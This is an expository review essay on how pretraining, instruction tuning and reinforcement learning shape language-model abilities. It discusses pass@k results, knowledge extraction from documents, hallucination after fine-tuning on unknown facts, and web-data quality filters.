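A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% success rate on each of two problems, and training raises the rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The model's average score rises from 2% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 92% to 50% with 128.

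Yue's team found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on a single attempt at maths, coding and picture-based problems, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

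A model with hundreds of tries at a maths problem could reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The coding results also suggest that the model's success isn't just luck, since guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

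*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the 29 GSM8K problems that one small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. It already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these abilities weren't very hard to bring out. In the same study, another 2,000 steps of training past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

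Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a model trains on long worked solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. These solutions are instruction data, and they seem to have added an ability that the base model lacked or showed only very rarely.

### Longer training runs

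Yue's team allowed that more reinforcement learning might give a different answer, and researchers at NVIDIA argue that it does. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from the starting model grows until it outweighs the reward. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) were able to train for much longer by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which resets the penalty to zero.

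Liu and colleagues report that their models beat the starting models across a wide range of attempts per problem, and solved some problems that the starting models never did. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the same resets on a model with 1.5 billion weights and reports gains of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The starting model had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense. That earlier training probably included far more maths and code than puzzles, which would explain why puzzles had the most room for improvement.

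Longer training also has limits. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that a ProRL model had also lost some abilities. On 22 problems, the starting model occasionally got the right answer, but the ProRL model failed 256 times out of 256, usually by giving the same wrong answer. For nine of these problems, the researchers gave the ProRL model the beginning of a correct solution to continue. It never reached the right answer with the first 128 tokens, but did so 2.3% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096. So the same training run can teach a model to solve some problems and make it lose the ability to solve others, which an average score doesn't show.

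### Experiments that control every stage

Nobody knows exactly what is in most models' pretraining data, so it's hard to say whether an ability that appears after reinforcement learning is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training tiny models (100 million weights) entirely on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program controlled how many operations each problem required and its subject, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

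The team pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the single-attempt score but not the score with 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the team trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, the 128-attempt score on longer problems also rose, by up to 42 points. Training on problems far too hard for the model worked less well, because it found few solutions to learn from.

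This largely reconciles the two views. Base models catch up with tuned ones mostly on standard maths and coding tests, which pretraining covers heavily, while the large gains from tuning come on puzzles that pretraining covers thinly.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the subjects of the problems. The pretraining data included problems of every length about one setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems about another. When these simple problems made up 0.1% or less of the data, later reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve harder problems about the second setting. When they made up 1%, reinforcement learning worked even for problems with 20 operations.

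The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to real models. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the share from that of the amount. The "pretraining text" also consisted of problems with worked solutions, unlike a web corpus or an encyclopaedia, so even the pretraining stage was practice at the task.

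Mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's ability also helped. Splitting a fixed computing budget between this mid-training and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using the whole budget for reinforcement learning. A lot of mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning worked best for moderately hard problems, while the hardest problems benefited from a larger share of reinforcement learning.

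### When reasoning data should enter training

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, asked a similar question with much larger models. They pretrained four 8-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, maths and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers made up a fifth of the mixture. One of these used a set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, another used a varied set of 336 billion tokens, and the third used both. The team then tuned all four models in the same way on the carefully chosen examples, and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning.

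| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice the tuning data | – | 34.0 | – |
| Small careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The scores are averages over different tests at each stage, so they are comparable only within a column. The model trained on both sets finished nearly 19 points ahead of the one trained on neither. Adding the careful set to the varied one made no difference immediately after pretraining but raised the score by about four points after tuning, so a base model's score can fail to reflect some of what its data contributed.

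Akter and colleagues conclude that tuning can't make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining, because a plain model, pretrained without such data, didn't catch up even when its tuning data were doubled. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. With doubled data, the plain model came within 3.3 points of the weakest of the models pretrained with reasoning data, and scored slightly higher than it in science. Those models had seen around 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and the doubling very probably added far less. To show that early data are better than late data, an experiment would have to give the plain model the same 200 billion tokens at the end.

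Some of the gap may also come from tuning that went badly. After reinforcement learning, the plain model scored 41.1 on MMLU. Straight after pretraining, it had averaged 47.1 across MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, so its MMLU score was probably above 47. The two evaluations used different prompting, but the drop suggests that the plain model was failing to use knowledge it had.

The study shows that a large amount of instruction data is very useful in pretraining. In a sense this supports pretraining, but the data that made the difference were questions and answers. The result gives some support for rewriting documents as tasks, and it has no bearing on whether articles are useful in pretraining.

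The team also found that the large, varied set helped far more than the small, careful one in pretraining, but the careful set helped more in tuning. The models averaged 45.0 after tuning on the careful set and 31.5 after tuning on the varied one. Doubling the varied data during tuning lowered maths scores by about five points.

### Tuning on wrong answers

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* that wrong examples in tuning data need not do lasting damage. They planted mistakes in correct GSM8K solutions and carried each mistake through the later steps. They varied the type of mistake, its position, the share of bad examples and whether the final answer was also wrong, which gave 361 versions of the training data, including the uncorrupted one. They tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each version and then applied reinforcement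 learning with the correct answers.

After tuning alone, average accuracy was 43.6% with clean data and 13.8% when every example was corrupt. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60% regardless of the tuning data. Across all the versions, scores before and after reinforcement learning were practically uncorrelated.

The team then tuned the model on eight three-line examples of false sums, including one in which 655 plus 115 equals 26. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 69.3%. The model that started from clean GSM8K solutions scored 60.7%, and one with no tuning scored 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from tuning and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

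The improvement over no tuning is large, but the advantage of false sums over real solutions is less certain. Eight examples of correct sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no good reason for wrong sums to work eight points better. Chance differences between runs could easily be that large. These scores are also for two attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, the model with no tuning reached 80.1% and the others were less than ten points ahead, so much of the effect of the eight examples was to make correct, readable answers more frequent.

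Misra's experiment used one small model and one set of easy problems. OLMo 2's mid-training pool had included billions of tokens of instruction data, so the model had probably already seen plenty of worked problems. The experiment also depended on a reliable checker. Reinforcement learning could repair the damage because the right answers to over 7,000 problems were available. A developer tuning a model to give legal advice usually has no such list, so errors in the examples would be much more likely to stay.

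### What a model can do and what it does when asked

Whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts or how long a program one allows. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 tries has the ability by Yue's measure but not by any ordinary one. No fact about the model settles which measure is right, but the choice greatly affects what the data are worth.

Someone who can easily check answers can make use of anything the base model is able to produce. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can generate 200 programs and keep one that passes. In that situation, most of the value comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning mainly reduces the computation needed to find a correct answer.

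Most people ask a model once and read the reply. Someone who wants a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a diagnosis has no program to pick the best of 200 versions, and may not be able to recognise it themselves. For these users, data that raise a success rate from 2% to 90% are nearly as useful as data that add a new ability. There also seems to be a lot of room to improve single-attempt results. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

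The main value of pretraining is therefore that it makes later data effective, and the experiments with random weights leave little doubt about that. Instruction data and reinforcement learning account for much of the difference a user notices. They can also add abilities, at least when the problems are slightly too hard for the model or a stronger model writes the solutions. I would put less weight on any precise split between what pretraining and tuning contribute, because the best-controlled experiments used very small models and the largest experiments changed several things at once.

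Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, code and puzzles, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. But a model that has never seen the name of the editor of *Oppenheimer* can't work it out by reasoning, and if it produces the name on the two-hundredth attempt, it has probably guessed. Raghavendra's news questions were the only test here that depended on such facts, and the models did badly on them until the team supplied the facts.

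## How facts in documents become answers to questions

A model can reproduce the *Oppenheimer* article word for word and still fail to answer who edited the film. When it is trained to predict "Jennifer Lame", the preceding text includes the director, the cast, the Manhattan Project and the 1954 security hearing, followed by the words "Editing was handled by". The loss is equally low whichever of these clues the model uses, so training doesn't force it to connect the name with "Oppenheimer" and "editing" alone. A question supplies only those two clues, so the model may have the name stored in its weights but be unable to retrieve it when asked.

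Researchers use the term "knowledge extraction" for answering a question from a fact that appeared in the training data only as part of a document. This is hard to test in ordinary models because the web contains many quizzes and interviews, which pair questions with answers. When a model answers correctly, it may have extracted the fact from an article, or its training data may have included the same question with its answer.

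### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta.

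They trained a small model (124 million weights) from scratch on all the biographies, tuned it on questions about half the people, and then asked it about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

| Training | Correct answers about the held-out half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, then question tuning | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies each, then question tuning | 41% |
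| One biography each in five sentence orders, then question tuning | 70% |
| One biography each, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |
| Five differently worded and shuffled biographies each, then question tuning | 96.6% |

The model scored only 9.7% even though it had memorized the biographies. It predicted the first token of each detail in them with over 99% accuracy, and a model more than five times as large did no better at answering questions after training on them 1,350 times. The 9.7% average also overstates how well the model did on most details, because it got 33% of birth dates right but only about 5% of the other five details on average. The birth date was the only detail that always came straight after the person's name.

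Mixing questions into pretraining worked far better, though it took a lot of questions, which made up four-fifths of the training entries. The model first learned the answers to questions about half of the people, then memorised those people's biographies, and could answer questions about the other half only much later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who "study to pass the test".

The rewordings gave the best result, even though they contain no questions or additional facts. This suggests that the question-and-answer format isn't what makes a fact usable. The model still needed question tuning afterwards, but the tuning worked only because of how pretraining had presented the facts.

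### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why rewording helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers at one point in a text. They froze the trained network, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and checked how early in a biography a probe could predict each detail.

With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy on employers stayed at about 2%, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything that came earlier in the biography. In effect, it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the name Anya Briar Forger.

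With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six details almost perfectly right after the name. Shuffling meant that the employer might come before the university, so the name was the only reliable clue to the other details.

They also gave the network only a person's name and used a probe to predict the person's details. Across the training sets, the probe's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions after tuning. If pretraining hadn't attached a fact to the name, none of the tuning settings they tried could fix that.

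Developers can't reword every fact, but rewording some may be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left everyone else with one. They then tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Its accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those biographies hadn't changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach details to names, and did the same for everyone. When the researchers replaced the celebrities with a general dataset called WikiBook, the model's English improved but it still struggled with the biographies, so general factual text wasn't enough, at least at this size.

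In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight language models memorise pairs of names and facts joined by a meaningless token, then tuned the models on a small set of ordinary prompts. The models could then use the memorised facts in response to meaningful prompts. This result is probably compatible with the earlier one, despite the apparent conflict, because a bare pair puts the fact right beside the name, as the biographies did with birth dates. Rote learning seems to cause trouble mainly when the text contains other clues that the model can use instead of the name.

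### Stored facts in larger models

Large models still fail to recall many facts that they have stored, even though they are much bigger than the biography models and the web describes popular subjects in many different ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, who edited *Oppenheimer*, and which 2023 film Jennifer Lame edited).

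GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed. But of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storing and knowing. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. If a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each of the four, only about 72% of the facts would count as known. The article's text could also help a model guess.

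Better evidence that models store facts they can't recall directly comes from letting them reason before they answer. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. For example, a model that first writes about a film may produce clues that lead it to the editor's name. In multiple-choice tests, models also recognised the answers to reversed questions about as easily as other answers, though they had trouble producing them unaided.

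Storage still limits smaller models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-weight version failed to store 23%.

### Questions before articles

Jiang and colleagues tried to teach new facts to Llama-2 after its ordinary pretraining. They used the openings of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which the model was unlikely to have seen, and tested it on questions about those films. Another 1,720 film articles and their questions were available for training.

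| Training of Llama-2 7B | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| Practice and test articles, then practice questions | 30.3% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Practice questions alone, then with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% |

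The third row shows the usual method, in which instruction tuning follows training on documents. It scored less than three points higher than training on the test articles alone. Putting the practice questions first, which Jiang's team call pre-instruction-tuning, raised the score much more. The 48.1% comes from an extended version in which the model was trained on questions alone before any articles.

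After enough passes, Llama-2 assigned a probability of almost 1 to every token in the test articles, so it could recite them, but it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. It still did much better than the biography model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama-2's pretraining included both documents and questions, which had already taught it something about extracting facts.

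The practice questions were about other films, so they couldn't have supplied the answers to the test questions. They must have changed how the model learned from the test articles or how it retrieved what it had learned. The effect of training order suggests that they changed how it learned. In one comparison, the model trained repeatedly on a film's questions and then on its article, and later scored 38.2% on the test films. With the article first, it scored 27.2%. The order mattered much less when the same questions and articles were repeated in every pass, with scores of 45.9% and 43.2%.

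Jiang's team also tested whether the answer counts for too little in an article's training loss. They halved the weight of every token that didn't appear in an answer, and this didn't help. But the test was mild, because if the editor's name makes up 1% of the loss, halving the other weights raises its share to only about 2%.

Pre-instruction-tuning helped even when the practice material was about subjects other than film, scoring 36.9% on the film questions, against 23.6% for the ordinary recipe. A model trained on Wikipedia questions and then on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies answered 58.1% of the questions about the biographies correctly, while one trained only on the biographies answered 29.6%. The gain was smaller on 93 questions that real people had typed into Google, where the score rose from 21.5% to 29.0%.

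None of these versions reached the 72.2% that the untrained model scored by reading the article. The 70-billion-weight Llama-2 came closer. It scored 62.7% with the version that gave the smaller model 45.4%, compared with 78.2% with the article in view.

### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model read each document and propose ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking a new fact to related ones, or explaining an idea by analogy. The model then applied each strategy separately, and the resulting texts became training data. In one version, the researchers prompted the model for general study strategies. In the other, they described the coming test, such as a trivia competition, and had the model come up with likely questions before choosing its strategies.

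Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same documents. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words. They then tested the models on two sets of questions. The first, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 questions from SimpleQA that have a Wikipedia article as a source. The second has questions from FinanceBench about information in companies' financial filings.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, information questions |
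|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Rereading the documents | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, strategies chosen for the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Rereading, or training repeatedly on the documents that contained the answers, helped little. Active Reading raised the score on the Wikipedia questions to the level the same model reached with the article in its prompt. The scores matched partly because the small base model was poor at using the article, whereas Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 90.6% with the article in its prompt.

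Active Reading did well even when the prompt didn't describe the test. The version with general strategies scored only three points lower on Wikipedia questions than the version that did, and it scored higher on the financial ones. Study material from a larger model didn't help. The 8-billion-weight model scored 62.3% with material written by the 70-billion-weight Llama, four points below its score with material it had written itself.

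The articles behind SimpleWikiQA make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added study material from more articles, making the set 16 times as large, the score dropped substantially. The model still gave plausible answers, but it often mixed up related facts. For example, when asked who won a certain engineering award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who appeared in the same article but had won the award in another year.

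They fixed this by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 30 times its previous value and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. The score recovered even when material from the SimpleWikiQA articles was only 2.5% of the mixture, with the same number of training steps on that material as before. They don't know why unrelated web text helps a model learn facts about an engineering award.

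With these changes they generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this material and a trillion tokens of ordinary text, going through both four times. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. It did better than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 (17.1%) and nearly as well as the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%).

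This is impressive for such a small model, but the method took a lot of text and training. The trillion tokens are roughly 400 times the Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, and the 8 trillion tokens of training exceed Olmo 3's whole pretraining run. The model still got more than three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong. Gains on more ordinary questions were modest, with its TriviaQA score rising from 64.3% to 68.5%, while the 405-billion-weight Llama scored 82.7%.

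The model may not need to choose its own strategies. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts that ask a model to rewrite a document as, for example, a mind map, a case study, a discussion between two readers, or a teacher's explanation. With the same number of training tokens, their method matched or beat the general version of Active Reading on three sets of questions. In an experiment with 200 Wikipedia passages, increasing the number of rewritten texts per passage from five to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%.

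### Tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Developers can also introduce new facts by accident. For example, a contractor's answer about a little-known film may include names the model has never learned. Tuning on such answers may encourage the model to make things up, as may have happened with the models that imitated ChatGPT.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They took questions based on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, and asked the untuned model each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and sorted known facts into three groups by how reliably the model produced the answer. They then tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on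 other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. After five to ten passes, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did almost no harm. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions dropped. A simple formula fits the results closely:

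$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the tuning set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned every example.

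The damage was much worse when the model was tuned only on unknown examples. Of the test questions it had reliably answered correctly before tuning, it got 95.6% right at the best stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

The best tuning examples were facts that the model sometimes got right. Tuning on them gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, and most of the improvement came on other facts it sometimes got right. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining, but that this involves learning more than style. If the model learned only style, facts it always got right should have worked just as well.

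### Why the errors spread

Gekhman's team also found that learning unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, made the model worse at answering other kinds of questions, such as who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Later work points to more specific causes.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people so that they could control which facts the model already knew. When they tuned it on university majors that were all unknown to it, its accuracy on other people's majors fell sharply. Across four kinds of fact, accuracy fell by more than half on average. Even a few unknown examples greatly reduced accuracy if the tuning set had no known facts of the same kind. The share of unknown facts within a kind mattered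 more than their share of the whole tuning set.

They then measured attention, which is how strongly the network draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. After the model learned unknown facts, it gave less attention to the person's name in a question and relied more on the words around it. This resembles the failure in the biography experiments, where the network had tied facts to the surrounding text. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and greatly reduced the errors.

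*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for why fine-tuning makes models hallucinate. The model might be learning to guess, running out of capacity to store facts, or confusing new facts with old ones about similar names. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented place names, each paired with a country. Some names looked real, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

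After the models learned a million new facts with realistic names, their accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the million facts used coded names, it fell by at most four. The models learned both sets completely, so a general lack of capacity can't explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the team replaced parts of the realistic names with code. The more the untrained network's representation of a name resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot, with losses ranging from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

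Their mathematical account treats the network as a memory that links a vector for each name, $k$, to a vector for each possible answer, $u$. Learning that a new place belongs to country $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last term measures how similar the two names are. If Bergadena is in Greece and its vector is close to Milan's, training on Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. A code has a vector far from Milan's, so Milan hardly moves.

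I don't think this quite rules out the habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess only about names that resemble the ones in its tuning data, in which case tuning on codes wouldn't harm its answers about real cities either. But interference explains the graded results more directly, and the remedy Kaplan and colleagues propose fits that explanation well. They first tuned a copy of the model on known facts only, then penalised the model for drifting from that copy's output probabilities while it learned new facts. This is similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. With the penalty, performance on old facts fell by two points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

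The problem is milder with ordinary instruction data. Tuning a small model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset lowered its factual accuracy by 2.6 points. With the penalty, tuning raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and the model's responses to general requests were also slightly better.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

If a tuning example contains a fact the model lacks, a developer can replace the answer with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a tuning set in which half the examples contained such facts. The tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model tuned on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

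Across all the questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered correctly. That is probably a good trade for medical questions but probably not for a pub quiz. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer no longer fell with additional training.

These examples are instruction data. Preference data could teach the same behaviour more flexibly. If the model hasn't learned a fact, the chosen response would be "I don't know" and the rejected one a wrong name. If it has learned the fact, the chosen response would be the right name and the rejected one "I don't know". A reward model trained on such pairs would score a correct answer highest, "I don't know" lower, and a wrong answer lowest.

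The size of the gaps determines how cautious the model becomes. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering pays when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$, the best time for a model to answer depends on $c$. With $c=1$, it should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With $c=3$, it should be at least 75% sure. If judges don't check facts and score a confident wrong name above "I don't know", $c$ becomes negative and guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

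The right label also depends on what the model knows. "I don't know" is the best available answer about *Oppenheimer*'s editor if the model has never learned the name, but a poor one if it has. A judge can't tell whether the model has learned the name from an encyclopaedia or from reading the two responses. The developer has to test the model first, as Gekhman's team did, and would need to test it again after adding facts.

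### What comes from the facts and what from the form

Practising questions about other films cannot teach the model the editor's name, so the training data has to include it. Once the article is in the training data, though, most of the measured gains come from how the facts are presented. Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.9% after repeated training on the Wikipedia articles and 66.3% after Active Reading on the same articles. In the Llama-2 experiment, training on the test articles raised the score by about 18 points, and practising on questions before training on the articles gave a score nearly 18 points higher than the ordinary recipe did.

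Active Reading beat plain question-answer pairs by 18 points. Lin and colleagues also checked whether the texts generated by each method contained enough information to answer 100 test questions. The question-answer pairs covered the most questions, and all the methods covered most of them once they had generated enough text, so the model had learned the facts in the pairs less well.

Lin and colleagues think variety explains the difference. Their study texts had fewer phrases in common than the question-answer pairs did, and Active Reading kept improving as more text was added, while adding more pairs stopped helping much. They didn't test the effect of variety separately, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it agrees with the biography experiments, in which researchers did vary it and accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% without any questions in pretraining. It also gives a reason to doubt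 that requests and answers should replace documents entirely, as they do in FineInstructions, because a model seems to need text that connects a film to its editor's name in several ways, and a question about who edited *Oppenheimer* connects them in only one.

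## Data quality and coverage: Wikipedia and instruction data compared

Most pretraining text consists of web pages that developers select by some standard of quality. For years that standard was usually Wikipedia, but some developers now use instruction data instead. Developers can compare the two standards fairly cleanly by swapping one for the other and keeping everything else the same.

### How a quality filter works

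In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. This is about 40 times the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. After removing spam and duplicates, they trained a small classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words to estimate the probability that a page belongs with the good examples. The team ranked the pages by this probability, kept the top 10%, and trained a language model on them. They used the good examples only to choose pages and didn't include them in the language model's training text.

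Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding the page among the good examples and on the web at large. The score is 0.5 for a page that is equally likely in both, and 0.91 for one that is ten times as likely among the good examples. A page scores high only if it resembles the good examples and differs from ordinary web text.

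A classifier that uses only words and word pairs can't check facts. If a page named the wrong editor for *Oppenheimer*, the page's score would hardly change.

### Two standards of good text

Li's team tried several sets of good examples, training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 138 billion tokens for each set. CORE is their average score over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

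| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and forum explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| A mix like GPT-3's (Wikipedia, books, web pages shared on Reddit) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

Half of the best-performing set came from OpenHermes 2.5, which contains instruction data written by language models. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its top-voted answer, so readers' votes helped determine which answers counted as good, as they did for LIMA's training examples.

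The figures without a classifier come from a separate comparison with the same training settings. If the runs were otherwise alike, choosing pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia gave worse results than using no classifier. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence, because random guessing would score 25.

In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different selection method and a smaller model. A model trained on the 40% of pages that best matched Wikipedia and books averaged 44.8% on seven tests, compared with 47.7% for randomly chosen pages and 50.2% for pages chosen by Li's instruction-based filter.

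Encyclopaedic text can still be a useful standard for choosing web pages, depending on the method. In another experiment, Li's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia, books and research papers, then kept the web pages it predicted best. This filtering raised the CORE score of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 27.5 to 29.0, while the instruction-based classifier raised it to 30.2.

The result is about how to choose text, so it doesn't show that instruction data is better training material than factual text. The winning models trained on ordinary web pages, many of which presumably state facts. A page that explains why the sky is blue is factual text even if someone wrote it to answer a question.

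### Adding and removing Wikipedia

Li and colleagues also tested whether reputable sources improve a web corpus. They replaced a third of the web text with a mix of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers from arXiv and code from GitHub.

| Web corpus | CORE, web text only | CORE, with the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
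| Li's filtered pages | 31.1 | 29.9 |

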